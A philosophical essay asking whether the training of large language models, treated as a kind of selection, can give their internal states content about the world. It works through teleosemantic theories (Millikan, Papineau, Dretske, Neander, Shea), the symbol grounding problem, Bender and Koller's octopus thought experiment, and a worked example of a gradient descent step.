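# Teleosemantics and Text: Can Selection on Language Alone Give a System Content About the World?

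## What is the problem with learning about the world from text alone?

Teleosemantics is a family of philosophical theories about how a state of a brain or machine comes to be about something other than itself. The theories differ in detail, but they share the idea that a state represents what it was selected for tracking. Philosophers developed them mainly for animals, whose ancestors' survival depended partly on how well their inner states matched their surroundings. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a new and awkward case. Something like selection shapes them too, but it acts on the text they produce, and in the simplest case a model has access only to sentences about things like dogs and rivers, not to the things themselves. It is an open question whether this kind of selection can give a model states that are about real dogs and rivers.

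### Content, reference and misrepresentation

Suppose Anna thinks there is milk in her fridge. The content of her thought is what would make it correct, namely that there is milk in the fridge. The thought refers to the fridge in her own kitchen, not the identical one next door. If her flatmate finished the milk last night, the thought has the same content and is still about that fridge, but it is wrong. This is misrepresentation, and most philosophers who work on content think that something is a representation only if it can misrepresent. A puddle carries information about last night's rain because the rain caused it, but it can't misrepresent the rain, since a puddle from a burst pipe would not be wrong about anything.

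Now suppose Anna and her flatmate agree that a red magnet on the fridge door means there is milk inside. The magnet also has content, but this content is derived, because it exists only because two people assign it. Anna's thought has intrinsic content, which means that it is about the fridge whether or not anyone interprets her. This is true even if she believes there is milk only because her flatmate told her so.

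People who argue about language models often confuse whether a model has states about the world with whether it understands anything or is conscious. A system could have states about the world without understanding or experiencing anything. Cells in the visual cortex, for example, respond to edges in the visual scene and are good candidates for representing them, but nobody supposes that a single cell understands what an edge is. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models can have content about the world, and they make no claim about understanding or minds. When they summarised their case on a philosophy blog in 2026, a reader, Wolfgang Stegemann, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. That is true, but it leaves open whether a system that understands nothing can have a state about temperature.

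### The dictionary and the octopus

The worry about symbols that lead only to other symbols is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated it with someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, whose definitions lead to still more. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since codebreakers do something similar with ancient languages by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. He then considered a learner who has no first language and no source of information except the dictionary. He thought this task impossible, because the learner could go from definition to definition forever without finding out what any character stands for.

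Harnad was attacking the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. An outsider can interpret such symbols as standing for horses or stripes, but the interpretation is "parasitic" on the meanings in the outsider's head, as it is with the words in a book. Harnad left open whether machines could have meaningful symbols, and he sketched one that might. A system could learn from sensory input to pick out horses and stripes. It could then acquire "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes", and recognise a zebra the first time it meets one. On this view, a system can learn the meanings of many words from other words, provided a few words connect to something that is not a word. Harnad did not claim that even this combination of symbols and sensory learning would guarantee subjective meaning.

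Harnad's solution used neural networks to link names to things through the senses. Today's language models are also neural networks, but those trained only on text lack this sensory link, so they are neither the pure symbol manipulators he criticized nor the hybrids he proposed. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate his puzzle for vectors, the lists of numbers that such networks use to compute.

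Thirty years after Harnad, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", based on what B used to send in reply to similar strings. But when a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon, the octopus cannot help.

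Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) that matches each expression *e* with the communicative intents *i* it can evoke. Those intents concern something outside language. A learner trained only on text sees the expressions but not the intents, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text would let it recover the pairing. The octopus story is meant to support this claim. However long the octopus listened, it could not pick out the coconut from a row of physical objects.

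Bender and Koller's argument is narrower than its reputation suggests. They use the term "language model" only for systems that learn solely by predicting strings, and they exempt systems whose training data contain more than form, such as reading tests in which someone has marked how one passage bears on another. A chatbot tuned on human ratings arguably falls outside their claim as worded, whether or not the ratings help.

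Their forecast about behaviour is also out of date. When they tried the plea about the bear on GPT-2, a model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" A present-day chatbot will give the person with the sticks sensible advice. That does not show that the chatbot's words are about bears. But the octopus's signals could be about something even if it failed to pick out the coconut. To use Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, most people have never been near enriched uranium and few could pick it out from a row of metals, yet they can talk about uranium.

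Bender and Koller were asking about understanding, but Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies their octopus example to representation. If a system's inputs, outputs and training data are all text, it is hard to see how it could come to represent coconuts. Williams adds that this intuition is strongest for someone who already assumes that only causal or informational links to things can give a state content about them.

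### How a language model is built

Building a language model starts with cutting text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that gives a position in a space of many dimensions. Layers of arithmetic then transform each vector according to the tokens around it, and the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had more than a hundred billion of them.

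The parameters start out random, so the model's first guesses are worthless. In pre-training, the first phase, the training program takes a stretch of existing text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" becomes more probable. Nobody labels the data by hand, and the program doesn't check whether the text is true, so if the text contains a falsehood, the false word becomes more probable in the same way. Over hundreds of billions of words, this process puts tokens that occur in similar contexts near one another in the space, with "town" close to "city" and "income" close to "payment".

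After pre-training, a model produces plausible continuations of text, which are not necessarily answers to questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on instructions paired with suitable responses. In the next stage, preference tuning, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one by standards such as helpfulness, harmlessness or factual accuracy. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers of the preferred kind more probable. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict the judges' preferences, and the algorithm uses its scores to make the adjustments. The judges live in the world and may know a good deal about it, but they contribute only verdicts on pieces of text to the training.

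Many current systems also take in images, search the web or run code, and some control robots. One reason to start with the text-bound model is that it is the hardest case for anyone who thinks language models have content about the world. If a text-bound model can have such content, a system doesn't need a camera to have it.

### Five senses of grounding

"Grounding" is the usual word for whatever would connect the vectors to the world, but researchers use it for several relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world it stands for, as the word "dog" connects to dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects a representation to sensory or motor representations inside the same system, such as a stored image of a dog. Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "dog" to "pet" and "furry". Two speakers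 achieve communicative grounding when they adjust to each other until they use "dog" for the same concept. Epistemic grounding connects a word to a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination that only referential grounding is at issue. If "dog" gets its meaning from an inner picture, we can still ask what makes it a picture of dogs. If it gets its meaning from "pet" and "furry", the same question arises for those words. A database of facts, or a conversation in which people settle on a shared usage, needs representations that already have content. They allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them. The argument is slightly unfair to Harnad, who supposed that the inner images were causally connected to the objects that produced them. But then the connection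 to the objects provides the grounding, which is their point. Even Cojocariu (2026), who thinks the problem remains unsolved, agrees with this step in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*.

Another reply to the octopus argument is that meaning doesn't rest on reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, locate the meaning of a concept in its role among other concepts. We can understand "postage stamp" without having surveyed everything it could apply to, which might include stamps of clear glass or pheromones used by intelligent ants. The concept depends instead on its ties to payment, letters and delivery, and on this view a model whose internal states stand in similar relations has a good part of the meaning. Reference is one aspect of a concept's role, and it matters only for some concepts. That may well be right about meaning, but it does not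 settle whether a model's "coconut" state is about coconuts, and Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks some of the concept, such as what a coconut looks like. Relations alone also can't determine what a state represents, because many things can share the same relations. A family tree without names, for example, fits every family of that shape. Williams raises the same difficulty about the geometry of a model's vectors, since a structure that mirrors one part of the world will also mirror many other things.

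### Selection with a criterion that applies to text

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) calls scepticism about text the most commonly accepted view. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), people have perception and bodily engagement with things, while any grounding available to a language model is "human-delivered". Defenders of content in language models can accept that description. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also traces any reference a model might have to the marks that human referring leaves in language. Much of the disagreement is over whether a connection to the world through other people's sentences is enough to give a model content about it.

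A connection alone would not be enough, since the puddle has one too, so teleosemantics adds a requirement about history. In the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a state carry information about something in the world and that past selection have given it the function of carrying that information. Selection needs a criterion of success that separates the variants that persist from those that disappear. For a foraging animal, the criterion involves the food itself, because an animal that misjudges what is edible goes hungry. In pre-training, the criterion is whether the model gave high probability to the next token of a document, and in preference tuning it is whether a judge preferred one string of words to another. The problem is whether states preserved by a criterion that applies only to text can have the function of tracking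 anything beyond the text.

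## How does a history of selection give a state its content?

Hearts pump blood and make a throbbing sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but hearts are for pumping blood. One way to explain the difference is that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. *Function and Teleology* illustrates this with windshield wipers, which cars have because wipers clear water off the glass. Similarly, animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because those hearts throbbed. If selection can explain what a heart is for, perhaps it can also explain what a state of a brain or machine is about.

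### Functions as selected effects

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright with turning the debate in this direction, and he describes much of the later literature as refinement of Wright's idea. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander did much of this refining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes Neander's 1991 definition, on which an organ's function is to do what earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. This is called the organ's selected-effects function, though Millikan's term is "proper function".

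An organ has such a function because of what its predecessors did, so it can have the function without performing it. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we can call it defective. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, makes the same point about devices in general, and Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, argues that biologists need a notion of function that allows for failure. Failure can even be the usual outcome. Nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, but fertilization is still their function, because the few that succeeded in the past explain why there are sperm today.

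The relevant history is usually fairly recent. Emus descend from birds that flew, but an emu's stubby wings no longer have the function of flight. Selection also doesn't have to act on genes. Millikan allows for functions that come from cultural transmission, and other teleosemanticists for functions that come from learning. Justin Garson goes further and argues that a process can count as selection if it retains some items and discards others, even if the survivors aren't copied. Teleosemanticists need some extension of this kind to account for concepts like that of a carburettor, which natural selection can't have favoured in our ancestors.

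Some philosophers think history is the wrong basis for defining functions. The causal-role account, which The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* contrasts with selected effects, counts any causal role that a part plays in a complex system as a function. Generating pressure waves is then as much a function of the heart as pumping is, and it becomes hard to say when a heart is malfunctioning. The goal-contribution account, which The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Functions* (2024) presents as a rival to selected effects, defines a function as a regular contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. This account depends much less on history, so it may do better with "swampman", an imaginary exact double of a person that forms by accident and therefore has no history of selection. But it is hard to apply to a language model, which has no obvious biological goals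 and does have a history of training.

### Why functions make mistakes possible

Suppose Joan sees a small fox at dusk and takes it for a cat. On a simple causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Since a fox caused Joan's state, the state represents something like "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right after all. The same would happen with anything else that fooled her, because each new cause would become part of the content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

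Measuring how strongly Joan's state correlates with cats doesn't help us tell which of the exceptions, if any, are mistakes.

A function supplies the missing standard because it depends on only some of what happened in the past. If Joan's kind of state persisted because it correlated with cats, its function concerns cats, and it is an error when a fox triggers it. Like the damaged gland, the state is then failing to do what its history determines it is supposed to do. "Supposed to" has no moral force here, since teleosemanticists treat the standard as a fact about the past.

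Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of a state's selection history determines its content. Millikan and Papineau hold that content depends mainly on what the state's users needed from the world to succeed, while Dretske and Neander hold that it depends on what the state's producers responded to.

### What the user of a signal needs

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the leopard call they run into trees, at the eagle call they look up, and at the snake call they look down. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses these calls to show how a signal's content can depend on its consumers, here the monkeys that hear it. Looking up helps them only if there is an eagle nearby. So the call means that there is an eagle, and it would still mean this even if the callers also produced it for fast-moving clouds and low-flying aeroplanes.

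Papineau states the condition in general terms. Suppose a consumer responds to a representation *R* with behaviour *B*, and the consumer's biological function is to achieve an end *E*. Then *R* represents the condition *C* that ensures that *B* brings about *E*. For the monkeys, *R* is the call, *B* is looking up, *E* is survival and *C* is the presence of an eagle. The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal. If a monkey's visual system produces a state that makes its motor system raise its head, that state is about eagles for the same reason the call is.

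The signal still needs an interpreter on this account, but the interpreter only has to act on it. If the call got its content from a thought in the hearer's head, we would have to explain where that thought got its content, and so on. Papineau avoids this regress because he counts a monkey's looking up in response to the call as interpreting it.

Millikan's version concerns whole families of signals. Like Papineau's, it dates from the mid-1980s, when, according to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, their books and papers started the teleosemantic programme. It has two conditions:

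1. *R* belongs to a family of signals that a producer sends to a consumer, and selection or learning has fitted the producer and the consumer to each other.
2. On the past occasions that explain why consumers of this kind survived, they succeeded because the signals in the family corresponded to states of the world according to a systematic rule.

The content of *R* is the state of the world that the rule pairs with it. Millikan calls the circumstances of those past successes "Normal", with a capital N because they needn't have been usual. An egg is a Normal condition for a sperm, although few sperm meet one.

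In a honeybee's waggle dance, the direction and length of the waggle run vary with the direction and distance of the nectar, and the bees that watch fly off accordingly. Even a dance with a new combination of direction and length can have content, because the rule relating dances to nectar locations covers it. Millikan extends the account to maps, graphs and sentences.

Not everything we represent bears on survival. Papineau deals with this by giving the parts of a system specific functions. The heart's specific function is to pump, and it performs that function even if failing lungs leave the blood without oxygen. In the same way, Anna's desire for milk has the function of getting her milk, whether or not the milk does her any good. When she goes to the fridge, her belief has the content that there is milk in the fridge, because that is the condition under which going there will satisfy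 the desire. But her success also depends on other beliefs, such as where the fridge is, and on facts she may have no beliefs about, such as the strength of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed way of keeping such background facts out of the account.

### An alarm that is usually wrong

Imagine an animal that flees when it hears an alarm. It loses 1 unit, in energy and feeding time, if it flees, and 100 units if it is caught. For simplicity, assume that fleeing always works and that staying put when there is a predator always ends in capture. If *p* is the chance that there is a predator, the animal loses 100*p* units on average by staying and 1 unit by fleeing. Fleeing is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than 1 in 100.

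Now suppose a predator causes only one alarm in 20, and clouds and rustling leaves cause the rest. Over 20 alarms, an animal that always flees loses 20 units of fitness, while one that ignores them loses 100 on the one occasion when there is a predator. Selection will favour fleeing, even though the alarm is wrong 95% of the time.

The alarm is still about predators, because escaping the single real predator explains why the animals kept the habit of fleeing. The 19 needless flights can't explain it, since they used up 19 units and gained nothing. If there were no predators, fleeing would only do harm and selection would remove the habit, whereas the habit would be even more beneficial if there were no clouds or rustling leaves. A state's content therefore need not be its most frequent cause. Papineau makes the same argument without figures. He supposes, without claiming this of real vervets,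 that clouds and aeroplanes set off the vast majority of eagle calls, and he points out that a wasted glance does far less harm than a missed eagle.

Accuracy still matters up to a point. If the alarm were right only once in 200 times, the animals would lose 200 units by responding for every 100 they saved, and selection would remove the response. But how accurate the alarm must be depends on the size of the losses. If capture meant a loss of 1,000 units, responding to an alarm that was right once in 200 times would save the animals far more than they lost.

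Papineau's condition counts against the reply that the alarm means "there is at least a 1 in 100 chance of a predator" and is therefore nearly always right. Only the presence of a predator, not a small chance of one, ensures that fleeing saves the animal from something. The reading is more tempting for someone who starts from the evidence that sets off the alarm, since that evidence never establishes more than a chance.

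A more awkward case is a belief that is useful because it is false. Psychologists have found that most healthy people overrate their own social standing. Papineau imagines, again without vouching for the biology, that this has a purpose, because people who think well of themselves are more enterprising. The belief would then serve a biological function precisely when it was false. He answers that the belief has two functions, keeping up morale and guiding behaviour towards what the person wants, and that only guidance bears on content. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money, confident of winning, won't get it if they are wrong. His answer seems right as far as it goes, but it means that we can't infer a state's content from just any benefit that helped to preserve it.

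### What the producer of a state responds to

Fred Dretske based his account of representation on information. In his terms, a state *R* indicates a condition *C* if *C* obtains and, given *R* and suitable background conditions, the probability of *C* is 1. A state can't indicate a predator that isn't there, so indication alone can't explain error. Dretske therefore added a function, so that *R* represents *C* if *R* has the function of indicating *C*. Because things often fail to perform their functions, *R* can represent *C* even when *C* doesn't obtain.

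Under this strict definition of indication, the alarm that is right once in 20 times has never indicated a predator, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. Millikan's version avoids this problem because it requires only that the signal matched the world often enough for its users to benefit.

Dretske saw a different difficulty, which he illustrated with marine bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. They contain magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so, in their native waters, down into mud with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can draw them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. We could say that the bacteria have misrepresented where the safe mud is, but we could equally say that the magnets have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Selection seems to have favoured indicating both,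 since the magnets indicated the mud only by indicating the field.

This is the problem of distal content, and it also arises in human vision. When you look at a chair across the room, you see a chair and not a pattern of light, although the chair affects you only through the light. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature can represent a distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of nearer signs could be the content instead. This is hard to accept for senses an animal has from birth, and he later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

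Neander's solution keeps Dretske's focus on causes but does without learning. She restricts her theory to perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a perceptual state *R* has the content that *C* is present, and not that some nearer cause *P* is present, if:

1. selection favoured the perceptual system for producing *R* in response to *C*; and
2. where selection also favoured it for producing *R* in response to *P*, this was because responding to *P* was a means of responding to *C*, and not the other way round.

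An animal's eyes respond to light as a means of responding to chairs, rocks and other animals, not the other way round. Critics have questioned whether the second condition is consistent with the rest of Neander's theory, and whether it gives the right contents for smell. Still, the condition shows that a theory based on causes doesn't have to identify content with the nearest cause. Such a theory doesn't have to identify content with the most frequent cause either, because content depends on which responses selection favoured.

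### Correlation and structure in the service of a task

The vervet calls have a clear producer and consumer, but the parts of a brain exchange signals in every direction, and it is often unclear which part is the producer and which is the consumer. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a version of teleosemantics that doesn't depend on this division. It also sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states to concentrate on the simpler states that cognitive scientists study.

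Shea's theory begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes would not meet this condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes would just meet it. The stabilising process can be natural selection, learning with feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's persistence. A review, *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, gives the example of earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil better for earthworms. Shea also allows for functions that come from a designer.

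For a state to have content, the system must have a task function and perform it using internal parts that stand in an exploitable relation to things in its environment. The relation can be a correlation, as when something is more likely to be moving on the left if a certain cell is active. It can also be a structural correspondence, in which relations among the parts mirror relations among things outside. Shea's main example of such a correspondence is the cognitive map in a rat's hippocampus, whose parts stand for places. On his view, the relevant relation is the one that explains how the system performs its task.

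The last requirement answers part of the worry about family trees and other structures that match too many things. A rat's map of a maze might by chance also match the layout of a sewer in another city. But the sewer doesn't help explain how the rat gets to its food, so the map is not about the sewer.

### The frog problem

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. Many of them are flies, which it eats. The example has been a test case since Jerry Fodor used it to argue that selection can't determine content. He asks us to imagine that, where the frog lives, all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. He argues that we could then say equally well that the frog's detector has the function of detecting flies or of detecting small, dark, moving things. The choice affects what counts as a mistake. If the state that triggers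 the tongue is about flies, a frog that snaps at a passing pellet has misrepresented it. If the state is about small, dark, moving things, the frog has represented the pellet correctly but gets no food.

Fodor's assumption is unrealistic, but the problem doesn't depend on it. The detectors of ancestral frogs responded to dark moving things, which helped the frogs catch flies, which in turn got nutrients into their blood and kept them alive to breed. Each step helped preserve the detector, so each is a plausible candidate for its function.

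On Millikan's version, the state means "frog food here". Its consumer is the prey-catching system, whose function is to feed the frog, and snapping at something feeds the frog only if that thing is food. Papineau thinks feeding is one step too far along the chain of effects. If a frog catches a fly but can't swallow it, the swallowing mechanism is at fault and the prey-catching system has done its job. He takes that system's specific function to be catching flying insects, so on his view the state means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction.

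Neander gives the opposite answer. A frog's eyes can't respond to whether something is nutritious or belongs to the order of flies, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. Their eyes did respond to a set of visible features, so the state means "something small, dark and moving". On this view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake. Mistakes are still possible, for example when a frog with a damaged brain snaps at an experimenter's hand.

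Under Dretske's 1986 requirement, the frog's state has no determinate content unless the frog can learn new ways of detecting flies. Shea's theory resembles Millikan's and Papineau's on this case, because the state's correlation with dark specks would explain how frogs feed themselves only through its correlation with something they can eat. Others have proposed the content "small, dark, moving frog food", or held that some vagueness in what frogs represent is harmless because it doesn't carry over to human thoughts.

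The disagreement seems to be partly about what we want to explain. Neander wants contents that help explain how frog vision works, and scientists who study the frog's visual cells describe them by the shapes and movements that excite them. To explain why frogs that snap at things tend to thrive, we have to mention food. Both are reasonable things to explain, and it isn't obvious that the same content must figure in both explanations.

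Paul Pietroski made the choice harder with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a state that red things trigger and that they enjoy being in, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's version the state means "no snorf here", and she accepts that result. On Neander's it means "red". Pietroski thinks Millikan's answer is absurd, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and kimu would join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

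Papineau responds that the state's content depends on how much the kimu do with it. If the state only sends them uphill, out of danger, "no snorf here" is a natural enough reading. If they also used it to find apples and avoid blood, the presence of red might explain all those successes, while the absence of snorf would not, and the state could well be about red. A state with many uses can thus have a more definite content than a state with one. This matters for language models, where the candidates for a state's content are the world, people's beliefs about it, and the text.

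### Contents without a history of their own

Unlike frogs and kimu, which have simple needs, people think about democracy and quarks and form desires that nobody has had before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. His ancestors can't have benefited from this desire, and he has had no chance to learn that it benefits him. Quarks pose a further difficulty. They are everywhere, so selection can't favour creatures for telling places with quarks from places without them.

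Millikan answers that new things can inherit functions from the mechanisms that produce them. An octopus has mechanisms in its skin whose function is to camouflage it. When it settles on a kind of seabed that no octopus has lain on before, the pattern on its skin is new, but the pattern's function is to hide the octopus on that seabed. Likewise, if natural selection favoured a mechanism for learning to recognise faces, the state that mechanism produces when you get to know a new colleague has the function of recognising that colleague, even though no earlier selection concerned the colleague in particular.

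Papineau could appeal to recombination in the case of the man with the phone. Once some beliefs and desires have content, the concepts in them do too, and the man can combine his concepts of phones, trees and burial in a new way. But recombination explains only new combinations of concepts that already have content, not how the concept of a quark first got its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sophisticated concepts the most serious objection to teleosemantics, but adds that no rival naturalistic theory has a clear account of them either.

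### Does selection yield content at all?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept much of this story about frogs but deny that it gives the frog's states content. They agree that selection has favoured states for responding to certain things and guiding behaviour, and that such states are directed at things in the world. But they argue that a state can guide a frog's tongue without having the function "of saying that 'things stand thus and so'". On their view, basic minds have no content, which arises only with social practices.

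Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, defend Millikan against them. Mann and Pain take their objection to require that a state with content be capable of being true or false, and that it represent its object in one way rather than another.

In their objection about truth, Hutto and Myin assume that teleosemanticists start with correlations and add functions to them. A correlation, such as that between smoke and fire, holds between types of event over many cases. Giving a state the function of correlating with something doesn't obviously make any single occurrence of that state true or false. Mann and Pain agree, and they concede that Dretske's and Neander's versions are open to this objection, but they argue that Millikan's is not. In Millikan's version, a bee's dance is supposed to match the location of the nectar because dancers and watchers evolved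 together, not because an existing correlation later acquired a use. The watchers' response to a dance determines where the nectar must be for their flight to succeed, and the dancer's function is to produce a dance that fits the nectar's actual location. If there is no nectar where the watchers fly, the dance is false, and this explains why they return with nothing.

This concession affects the debate about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a state carry information about the world and have the function of carrying it, which is the kind of theory that Mann and Pain leave open to objection. The requirement may still be strong enough, because a state with such a function can misfire, and Mann and Pain complain that two other critics, Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla, never say what truth needs beyond the possibility of misrepresentation. But anyone who relies on the requirement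 has to argue that misfiring amounts to being false, or find a consumer whose success depends on how the world is.

John Haugeland argued that truth requires more than biological function. He imagined birds that live among butterflies, some of them poisonous. Most of the poisonous ones are yellow, so the birds have come to avoid yellow butterflies. Because of a quirk in their visual system, they also avoid an edible kind with red and green stripes. Haugeland argued that biology gives us no grounds for saying that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because responding to the stripes is normal for these birds. He held that real representation requires a commitment to objects that behave consistently, and to checking one way of detecting a property against others. Mann and Pain reply that such a commitment might itself consist of functions. A more direct answer is available to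 Millikan and Papineau. On their versions of teleosemantics, the birds' state is about poison, not yellow, because avoiding a butterfly benefits a bird only if the butterfly is poisonous. Biology then does give us grounds for saying that the whole species is wrong about the striped butterflies.

The other demand is that a theory of content distinguish between ways of representing the same thing. Anna may believe that her landlord is rich and doubt that the man upstairs is rich, without realising that they are the same man. We don't seem able to draw such distinctions from a history of selection. If an eagle was the largest bird in the valley, a monkey that escaped the eagle also escaped the largest bird in the valley. Mann and Pain deny that teleosemanticists have to meet this demand, and point out that Millikan treats cases like Anna's without supposing that content includes a way of representing.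 Their reply seems right for questions about reference, because Anna's two thoughts are about one man and a theory of reference only has to explain why they are about him.

Burge objects that teleosemantic theories attribute representations too widely. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has them, and Shea's seems to extend them to many plants and bacteria. Burge thinks talk of representation explains nothing about such organisms. Some teleosemanticists accept that these organisms have representations and argue that saying so does explain something. Others add a condition, such as Peter Schulte's requirement that a system have senses that can track a constant property, like an object's size, while the stimulation changes. It would be strange to settle whether language models have content by first deciding about bacteria, but a theory on which models have content may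 also be one on which almost everything alive does.

Mann and Pain also worry that, apart from the demand about ways of representing, the dispute with Hutto and Myin may be merely verbal. Both sides agree about how the frog's eyes and tongue work together and about the role of selection. Millikan calls the frog's state true or false, while Hutto and Myin say it has "Ur-intentionality", a directedness without content that they also base on selected functions. So even if Hutto and Myin were right, we could still ask, in their terms, whether selection on text can direct a language model's states at anything except text.

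## Is training a language model a kind of selection?

A developer usually starts with one language model, and a training program repeatedly changes its parameters until the model predicts text well. Language models don't reproduce, so anyone who applies teleosemantics to them has to show that this kind of training counts as selection.

### What a process needs in order to confer functions

A process confers functions only if there are variants, some last longer than others, and they last longer because of something they do. Suppose a flood kills the brown beetles in a valley, and the green ones survive only because they happened to be on higher ground. Green beetles become more common, but their colour doesn't acquire a function, because it did nothing to save them. If birds had instead eaten the brown beetles because they were easier to see against the leaves, the green colour would have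 the function of hiding beetles.

Learning by trial and error can also be a kind of selection. A rat in a cage with a lever sniffs, scratches and climbs until it happens to press the lever and food drops out. Over the next few days it presses more and scratches less. Here the variants are one animal's actions at different times, and what lasts is a habit. The rat doesn't pass the habit on to other rats, but it presses the lever now because pressing produced food in the past. This explanation has the same form as the one for why animals have hearts.

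In their summary for a philosophy blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a state was selected because carrying information helped the system persist or reproduce. Read strictly, this would exclude the rat if it had enough other food to survive without the lever. For learning, it makes more sense to ask whether the habit or state persisted because of its effects. The same question suits language models better, since a developer may keep or delete a whole model for reasons unrelated to any particular state inside it.

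### One step of training

In pre-training, the program measures each prediction with a number called the loss:

*L* = −ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0.

Suppose the model has processed "The frog caught a" and the next word in the text is "fly". Without a certain internal state, it would give "fly" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. The state raises the probability to 0.5, which cuts the loss to 0.69.

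The program doesn't find this out by running the model with and without the state. It uses calculus to work out, for every parameter at once, how the loss would change if that parameter were slightly larger. These rates of change make up the gradient. Gradient descent then moves each parameter *w* a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate *η* is a small number that the developer chooses, and ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss rises as *w* rises. Let *w* be the strength of the connection through which our state raises the score of "fly", and let *a* be how active the state is. Then ∂*L*/∂*w* is −(1 − *p*) × *a*. With *p* at 0.5 and *a* at 1, this is −0.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 increases *w* by 0.05. If nothing else changes, the model will give "fly" a probability of about 0.51 the next time it processes these words. Each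 improvement is tiny, but training consists of a great many such steps.

If the state had been inactive, *a* would have been 0 and the connection would have stayed as it was. The program strengthens the connection because of what the state did on this occasion. If the next document says that the frog caught a cold, the state makes "fly" more probable at the expense of "cold", and the program weakens the connection by reducing *w*. Whether the state lasts depends on how often and how much it helps over the whole training text. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a connection that does nothing to lower the loss tends to fade.

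Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an experiment in which one part of a model seems to have replaced another in this way. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small model on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, on which 9 + 5 = 2. At first the model memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data it had acquired a general method, which treats numbers as positions on a circle, and the components that stored the memorised answers then disappeared. The model had thus contained two variants, both of which gave the right answers to the training sums, so training probably kept the general one because it could do this with smaller weights.

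### Changes in a computed direction

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Models tend to keep arrangements of weights that reduce the loss, much as animals tend to keep traits that make them fitter. The main difference, as they see it, is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in a direction calculated to reduce the loss. They think this doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because in both cases optimisation creates a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

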